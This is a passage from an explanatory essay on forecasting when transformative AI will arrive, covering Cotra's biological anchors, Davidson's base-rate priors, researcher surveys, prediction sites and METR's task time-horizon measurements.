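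Effective compute combines these trends into one measure by counting better algorithms as extra computation, which Cotra does relative to the algorithms of 2020. If a developer trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, using algorithms that need a tenth as much computation as those of 2020, effective compute is 10^29 FLOP. Cotra assumes that effective compute grows about 1.3-fold a year from better algorithms, 1.3-fold from falling prices and 1.4-fold from rising spending, or about 2.5-fold in total. Spending would reach its ceiling in the early 2040s, and growth would then fall to about 1.8-fold a year.

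Comparing the supply with all the anchors at once gives a probability for each year. The probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that many inputs were not well determined.

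Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within 10 to 20 years. If it was, Cotra told Filan, grant-makers could focus on particular companies and methods, because those might still matter when the technology arrived. If it was at least 30 years away, slower work such as educating high-school students would look better, because future AI researchers might still be children.

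### How the inputs have held up

Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Public estimates for the largest training runs of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a 200-fold rise in a little over three years, or about fivefold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of long-run growth for leading models.

The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs to Cotra's forecast and to Davidson's 2023 update against Epoch's data and projections. Crox's figure for growth in training computation is a little lower, at 3.6-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and prices, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch's figure is 200%, a threefold gain. As a result,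 effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold their forecasts implied.

Cotra had relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained newer image-recognition systems until each matched AlexNet, a system from 2012, and counted the computation each one used. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score than on everything such a model would have to do. Later work found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Estimates still vary widely, and the highest that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year.

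The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 18 years to rise 20-million-fold. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the other two trends stay as Cotra assumed, it takes about ten. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised her for giving important rates single values instead of ranges. Ranges would have made it clearer how much the date depended on algorithms, and would have put more probability on early dates.

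With Epoch's inputs, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion, but that means it agrees with other forecasts, not with an actual outcome. Although the inputs have improved, nobody can yet check the anchors in the same way.

Only the lifetime anchor has been partly checked. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP, yet no transformative AI followed. Cotra seems to have been right to give this anchor little weight.

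*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports Cotra's first revision of her forecast, which also raised the chance of transformative AI by 2030 to about 15%. She had earlier pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate the rest of science. She also thought that a model could learn to write code from quick feedback, which made the anchors that require less computation more likely. And she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At 2.5-fold annual growth, correcting that brings the date forward by two and a half years.

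In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Cotra gave a median of 13 years until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, she expected AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she gave a 10% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years. These forecasts concern different milestones, so the differences between them do not all reflect changes in her views. By 2026 she was also reasoning mainly from the length of the software tasks that AI systems could complete, and much less from comparisons with the brain.

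### Whether the brain is a guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, is the method's best-known critic. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the computation used by brains or evolution is not a useful guide to what an AI will need, because evolution and engineers reach their results in different ways. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have used that figure to predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could draw 20 watts.

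Yudkowsky also expected researchers to discover a new method before the 2050s that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such method had appeared by early 2026, since most progress had come from more computation and steadily better algorithms. But his conclusion that Cotra's dates were too late has held up better than her median forecast.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still valued the method for setting bounds on the date. If developers could afford the computation for even the high-end anchors this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is more than a century away. Similarly, Epoch AI treats training one giant model as a "soft upper bound", because it is an unusually brute-force approach and researchers may find one that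 needs less computation.

This defence works only if the high anchors are high enough. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that the highest of them may be too low. Its figure of 10^41 FLOP counts only the computation done by brains, but evolution tested those brains in a world of weather, food and predators. If developers had to simulate a comparable world to repeat the search, the simulation could take far more computation than the brains. The same problem hardly arises for a model that learns from stored text.

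Some critics think that data will run short before computing power does. One early reader of Cotra's draft thought the framework could accommodate this objection. Someone who expects a data shortage can raise the estimate of what training requires and replace the trend in algorithms with one for gathering data. This makes the method flexible, but it can't settle the disagreement, because most of the answer then depends on the numbers the user chooses.

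The choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. The median for the long horizon is 100,000 times the median for the short one, a difference that takes about 13 years to cover at 2.5-fold annual growth but only about five at 10.7-fold.

Evidence since 2020 also bears on Cotra's horizon anchors, in which the horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do tasks that take people hours, long waits for feedback may be less necessary than she thought. That would support the anchors that require less computation, though not conclusively, because developers now also train models on longer tasks. Astral Codex Ten argues that the shortest horizon is ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, and even hours, without being transformative. But this argument confuses the wait for feedback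 during training with the length of the tasks a finished model can do.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different complaint, that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any computing requirement. This was unfair to the model as a way of estimating dates, since different requirements still give different years. But nostalgebraist was right that the forecast depended heavily on a few growth rates, and noted in passing that the evidence for the rate of algorithmic progress was thin.

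### How long the gap would take to close

Suppose the largest training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a transformative model needs 10^34, close to the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Effective compute then has to rise 20-million-fold. The number of years this takes is

years = log(requirement ÷ starting point) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If each year computation grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The table gives the time at this rate and at three slower ones.

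| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to 10^34 FLOP | Years to 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 6 | 12 |
| 10.7-fold | 7 | 14 |
| 4-fold | 12 | 24 |
| 2.5-fold | 18 | 36 |

Even the full cost of evolution looks close if growth stays at 15-fold. It probably can't, as the next part explains.

The result also depends on the reference year for algorithms. Cotra's anchors are estimates of how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms, but 5 × 10^26 is an unadjusted count of operations in 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, the starting point should be about 240 times higher. The wait for 10^34 then falls from six years to about four at 15-fold growth, and from twelve to about eight at 4-fold growth. If algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, the wait shortens by at most about a year. Improvements measured on today's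 language models also might not save as much on a model millions of times larger.

### Money, power and chips

The 15-fold rate requires computation to grow fivefold a year, and falling prices offset only a small part of the added cost. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the cost of the largest run rises almost fourfold a year. If the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP cost $500 million, the largest run would cost about $2 trillion after the six years it takes to reach 10^34. That is more than five times Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American output. After twelve years, the largest run would cost about fifty times current annual world output.

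Growth in effective compute therefore has to slow well before it reaches 10^41, unless AI has already transformed the economy that funds it. Cotra's ceiling is a guess, and spending might exceed it if each new model earned enough to pay for the next, or if governments came to see the largest models as a matter of national survival.

If spending stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year and prices kept falling, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year (the third row of the table). Even that may be optimistic, because algorithmic progress might slow if researchers could no longer run more experiments each year than the last, though AI that did research might make up for this.

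Power would run short in much the same way. Suppose the largest run draws 150 megawatts and chips get 40% more efficient each year. Fivefold annual growth in computation would then multiply the power needed about 3.6-fold a year. After four years, one run would need about 24 gigawatts, the output of two dozen large nuclear reactors. A developer could halve the power needed by training for six months instead of three, but repeated doubling would soon mean waiting years for each model. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, though each site needs a grid connection and enough chips. Chip factories take years to build, so their owners must decide how much to invest long before they know what demand will be.

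Forecasters differ on when the slowdown will begin. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in computation will start to slow around 2029. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, gives his median date for transformative AI as 2038. The arithmetic above makes either year plausible, because costs that rise fourfold a year go from $1 billion to about $250 billion in four years. Which year is right depends on how much investors are willing to risk.

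A slowdown in the growth of computation changes how a forecast spreads its probability over the years, as well as its median. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. That is almost 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. She explained that spending can rise quickly while it is still low, so each year brings a large increase in computation and a good chance of success. Once the largest runs cost tens of billions of dollars, further increases come more slowly. One reader agreed that growth would slow at some point, but replied that her figures made sense only if she was fairly sure it would slow around 2040. Uncertainty about the date should make the yearly chance fall more gradually. On Cotra's figures, if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving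 in the following decade. Safety researchers would then probably have years of extra time before anyone had to decide about deployment, without any developer having to hold back a finished system.

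## Forecasts from base rates and from expert opinion

Forecasts based on computation depend on a guess about how much training is enough. Someone who distrusts such guesses can make a forecast without a theory of the brain, either by looking at how long ambitious research projects usually take or by asking AI researchers and experienced forecasters when they expect success.

### Seventy years of failure

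Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how likely a person isolated since 1956 should think AGI is by a given later date. People usually date AI research from the Dartmouth workshop held that year. Once a year, the isolated person learns only how many researchers worked on AI, how much computation they used, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. That covers a scientist's desk work but not the laboratory work.

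He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failed attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without success, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66 and the chance by 2036 was 20%. But the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is unreasonably high for a hard research project.

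Davidson therefore let the first-year chance, f, take other values. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (n + 1/f)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m / (m + n + 1/f − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. If f is 1/300, the yearly chance falls from 1 in 300 at the start to 1 in 370 after 70 failed years, which is where things stand at the end of 2026. The year 2100 is then 74 years away, so the chance of AGI by 2100 is 74/443, or about 17%. (Davidson's full formula also has a setting for how fast failure should lower the estimate, but it makes little difference within the range he found reasonable.)

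| First-year chance, f | Years of research that give an even chance of success | Chance by 2100, counting failures from 1956 | Chance by 2100, counting failures from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 38% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 30% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 17% | 19% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 6% | 7% |

The answer depends mostly on f, and the evidence for any particular value is thin. Davidson preferred values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and would pick about 1/300 if he had to choose one, though he called all his arguments fairly weak. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had set and reached, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success in a century, which gives 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that he thought f should be below 1/130. Unsolved mathematical conjectures gave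 the best data, with about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year, but building AGI is not much like proving a theorem.

The start date makes little difference unless f is large. Davidson considered 2000 because computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around then. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. If every year counted equally, that would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever f is. But early technological progress was very slow. When Davidson weighted years by their technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted for only about 140 modern ones.

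Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson tried counting each 1% rise in total research effort as one attempt, and then each 1% rise in the size of the largest training run. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% for research effort and 15% for computation. He combined the three, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

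The version that counts computation quickly became outdated. Davidson's cautious case assumes that by 2036 the largest training run will cost $100 million and the price per operation will have fallen to a hundredth of its 2020 level. Such a run would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which developers had nearly reached by 2025. By this measure, they made almost sixteen years' worth of attempts in five years, without success. Each failure slightly lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds, but as long as attempts keep coming three times as fast as expected, the chance of success per year is still higher than the forecast implied.

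A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the report, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. But f doesn't have to refer to a real event. As the table shows, choosing f = 1/300 means judging in 1956 that the field had an even chance of success within 299 years. People can debate that judgment without agreeing on what counts as a trial.

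A more serious weakness is that the person in isolation never learns what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low. The estimate of 1 in 370 for next year leaves out systems that, according to GovAI's 22-author paper, complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The method is more useful for rebutting the claim that 70 years of failure prove AGI is centuries away. If f is 1/300, those years lower the yearly chance by less than a fifth, so anyone who now thinks the chance is tiny must have started out thinking so for some other reason.

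### Multiplying the chances of separate steps

Another way to forecast is to list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the contest's definition to mean AI that does most human work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use at scale.

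| Step, supposing the earlier ones succeed | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chip factories and power stations | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
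| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five technical steps alone give about 1%, so most of the pessimism comes from technology, not politics.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) also multiplies probabilities, estimating the chance of catastrophe from six premises. The first is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science and engineering, make plans, and understand their own situation. Carlsmith gave this a 65% chance as a single judgement. His date is 27 years later, and his milestone is easier because it requires neither cheap labour nor robots for every trade. But the number of steps also affects the estimate, because multiplying many moderate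 probabilities almost always gives a low result. To get 65% from ten steps, each would need a chance of about 96%, and few people would be that confident about anything to do with AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If five steps each look 50% likely today and are independent, the chance of all five is 3%. But suppose there is an even chance that AI is generally easy, so that every step has a 90% chance, or generally hard, so that every step has a 10% chance. Each step still looks 50% likely, but the chance of all five is now about 30%. Each success is evidence that AI is easy, so the correct probabilities to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

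Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this trap and believed they had avoided it. They assumed, for example, that people would build chip factories much faster on the way to AGI than they do today. They also pointed out that success at one step can make success at a later one less likely, since a country that saw its rival about to invent AGI might start a war. Their 60% probability for robots still looks low if cheap AGI that can learn faster than people already exists, because it could do much of the engineering. But the AGI might not arrive until 2041, which would leave little time to build the robots.

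Their lowest figure, 16% for running costs, depends on a disputed estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure of about 10^15. They judged computers to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and expected hardware to improve by no more than two within 15 years. On Carlsmith's figure, the gap would already have closed. Raising the 16% to 80% would increase their overall estimate to 2%.

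Full research automation would also need less than they require. It would need laboratory robots, but not robots for most of the world's manual work, and a company would pay more than $25 an hour for a good scientist. If we leave out the steps for robots and mass production, raise the cost step to 50%, and keep their other numbers, the chance by 2043 is between 4% and 5%. That is about ten times their total, but still well below what the judges expected. Most of the remaining gap comes from the first two steps, which are about algorithms and learning. The explanation for each in their table begins "Hard to say," and the two steps together have a 24% chance.

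### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and answers common doubts about their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. All the respondents had recently published in one of six leading venues. To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each person only some of the questions. The 2047 date for machines that outperform people at every task comes from 1,714 respondents, and the 2116 date for the automation of all occupations comes from 774 others.

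*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the 69-year gap but doesn't establish which is right. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had to begin by giving dates for a truck driver, a surgeon, a shop salesperson and an AI researcher, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

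The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years in which they expected the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. The organisers don't know which form gives more accurate answers, so they gave the two equal weight.

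To turn the answers into one date, the organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. If someone gave chances for only 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, their chance for 2116 comes from extending the curve past their answers. The forecast of 2116 therefore deserves less trust than the forecast of 2047.

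Survey respondents also expected AI to be able to replicate a good machine-learning paper in 12 years, to research and write one in 19, and to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals in 22, which puts these dates between 2035 and 2045. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. These dates are probably better evidence about research automation than the date for automating every occupation, because they don't depend on AI being able to do jobs such as wiring a house or cutting hair.

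The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Both medians have stayed the same since 2016. AI researchers as a group therefore expect a dramatic speed-up, but probably not a sudden one. This fits the view that weak links in laboratory science will slow progress better than the view that AI will rapidly improve its own software.

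AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The date for a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for all occupations from 2116 to 2098. The two dates were still 56 years apart.

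The people who replied may not be typical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring. The 2024 sample probably leans the other way, with too few staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. These staff know the most about the newest systems, and many of them may expect earlier dates. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, which is a long time in this field.

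Respondents' median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This estimate covers every AI system that anyone might ever build and presumably accounts for whatever precautions respondents expect, so it is not the same as launch risk. Wording can greatly change these estimates too. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

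A much smaller poll shows how little researchers agree on what AGI means. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, while 52% said that it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the percentages are imprecise.

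### Panels and prediction sites

AI researchers know their subject but have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to correct for this with a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, whose answers it compares with those of superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts did on 71% of the questions, and the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

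The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's latest dates. The panel forecast when AI would meet a demanding standard, being better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives this century, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

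The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because 2050 is the halfway point of the 80% (0.8 × 0.5). People can easily misread 2050 as the date when the panel's overall chance reaches 50%, but that happens later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build up a record, gives much earlier dates than the panel. On its question list in July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters put the first general AI system at October 2032, and about 1,800 put a weaker version at August 2028. Users choose which questions to answer, and those who expect AI soon may be more inclined to answer these. The detailed tests that settle such questions may also be easier to pass than the panel's standard. Nobody can tell how much of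 the difference, about two decades, comes from the people and how much from the definition.

### A record of dates that came too late

Most groups of forecasters have moved their dates earlier. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines that could do every task by 2061, and in 2024 they expected them by 2042. In a survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 296 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. A similar group surveyed three years earlier had said 2059. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

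A forecaster who can see that the next revision will probably be to an earlier date should make it now. The pattern is therefore a reason to expect AI somewhat sooner than these groups say, but not to extend the trend mechanically, which would soon put the forecast date in the past. Mood may also explain part of the pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, while their forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and may have changed how people felt about the distant future more than what they expected of particular systems.

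Comparing forecasts with results is a better test. When researchers were asked in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. By 2026, according to GovAI, research staff at leading AI companies were delegating core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some were delegating all of their coding. An automated system had also generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. The 2023 respondents had not expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality paper until about 2042. Workshops accept weaker papers than main conferences do, so AI may still be some way from meeting that standard, but the 2042 forecast looks too late.

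The Forecasting Research Institute similarly said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark. Experts could underestimate progress on those tasks and still be right about when AI will replace a whole research group, because much of a group's work is judging what is worth doing.

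Some early forecasts have moved later too. A few years ago, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, had a median date of 2027 for AI able to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. He has since moved his dates a little later. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects slower progress, has moved his earlier, and his median for the full automation of remote work is now 2045. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The following month he said that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Heads of AI companies see unreleased systems before outsiders do, but they also use such claims to raise money.

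### Combining the forecasts

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord responds to this disagreement by arguing that most people should not choose a side. Many well-informed people disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range of dates has to believe that almost all the others are mistaken. Forecasters are also less certain than their medians suggest. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned.

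Kokotajlo's distribution has a similar shape but is narrower. He is forecasting the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% for everything later. On these figures, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have nearly a two-thirds chance of being wrong.

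In April 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Dates as early as Kokotajlo's depend on roughly that trend continuing.

Holden Karnofsky took a similar approach to Ord, weighing the computation forecasts, base rates and surveys available in 2021. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

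| Forecast | Milestone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Virtually any cognitive task, at human cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, two-thirds by 2100 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Most human work for under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
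| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | About 40% by 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | First general AI system | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Top experts' level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by 2030 |
| Ord, 2026 | Rate of scientific progress doubled | 50% by 2038 |

If these forecasts seem equally credible, it is better to combine them by averaging their probabilities for each year than by averaging their medians. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance by 2035 and has a median of 2030, while another gives a 10% chance by 2035 and has a median of 2060. Averaging the probabilities gives a 40% chance by 2035, whereas the average of the medians, 2045, hides the first forecaster's view that AI will probably arrive much sooner. Ord suggests a mixture of this kind for the distributions that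 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023.

The method used to average probabilities matters when forecasts are extreme. Suppose someone puts the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 60% and wants to combine this with the 0.4% estimate of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The plain average is 30%. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 7% because very confident forecasts count for more. That makes sense if the confident forecaster has information that the other lacks. The plain average is more suitable if the forecast is extreme because of how its author set up the calculation, as may happen when the probabilities of ten steps are multiplied together, since it treats each forecast as coming from a method that may be wrong.

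Averaging also assumes that the forecasts contain separate information. Many of these people read the same papers and one another's estimates, so their eight forecasts contain less information than eight independent ones would. The forecasts are also about different events, so Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and Ord's of 2038 could both be about right.

Karnofsky's estimate of 50% by 2060 is still close to the expert panel's 40% by 2050, even though the panel answered after five more years of rapid progress. But his 10% by 2036 now looks low, since Ord gives about a 20% chance within five years and Kokotajlo gives more than 60% before 2033. The largest change is in the chance of a very long wait. Karnofsky gave about a one-third chance of arrival after 2100 or never, whereas the median expert on the panel gives a fifth, and Ord gives a tenth for anything more than a century away.

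## What AI systems can do in research, and where the trend points

The earliest of these forecasts rely heavily on one trend. METR gives software tasks to people and AI systems, and estimates each system's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the system fails half the time. AI systems' time horizons grew from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in early 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

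*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, combined two existing collections of programming and research tasks with 66 shorter new ones. The suite has since grown to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal and a result that a computer can score. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent, which is a model with tools to run code and act over many steps, tries each task six times.

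METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's success from the time a person needs. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. If h were 16 hours and b were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

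A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it would take a person. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, as people often assume. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. Running an agent again after it fails doesn't always help. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

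### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
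| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Wide |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range of the suite |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. With horizons doubling every four months, even a 20% reduction would set forecast dates back by only about six weeks.

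The doubling time matters far more, and estimates of it depend on the starting year. METR's January analysis puts it at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow less than fourfold at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

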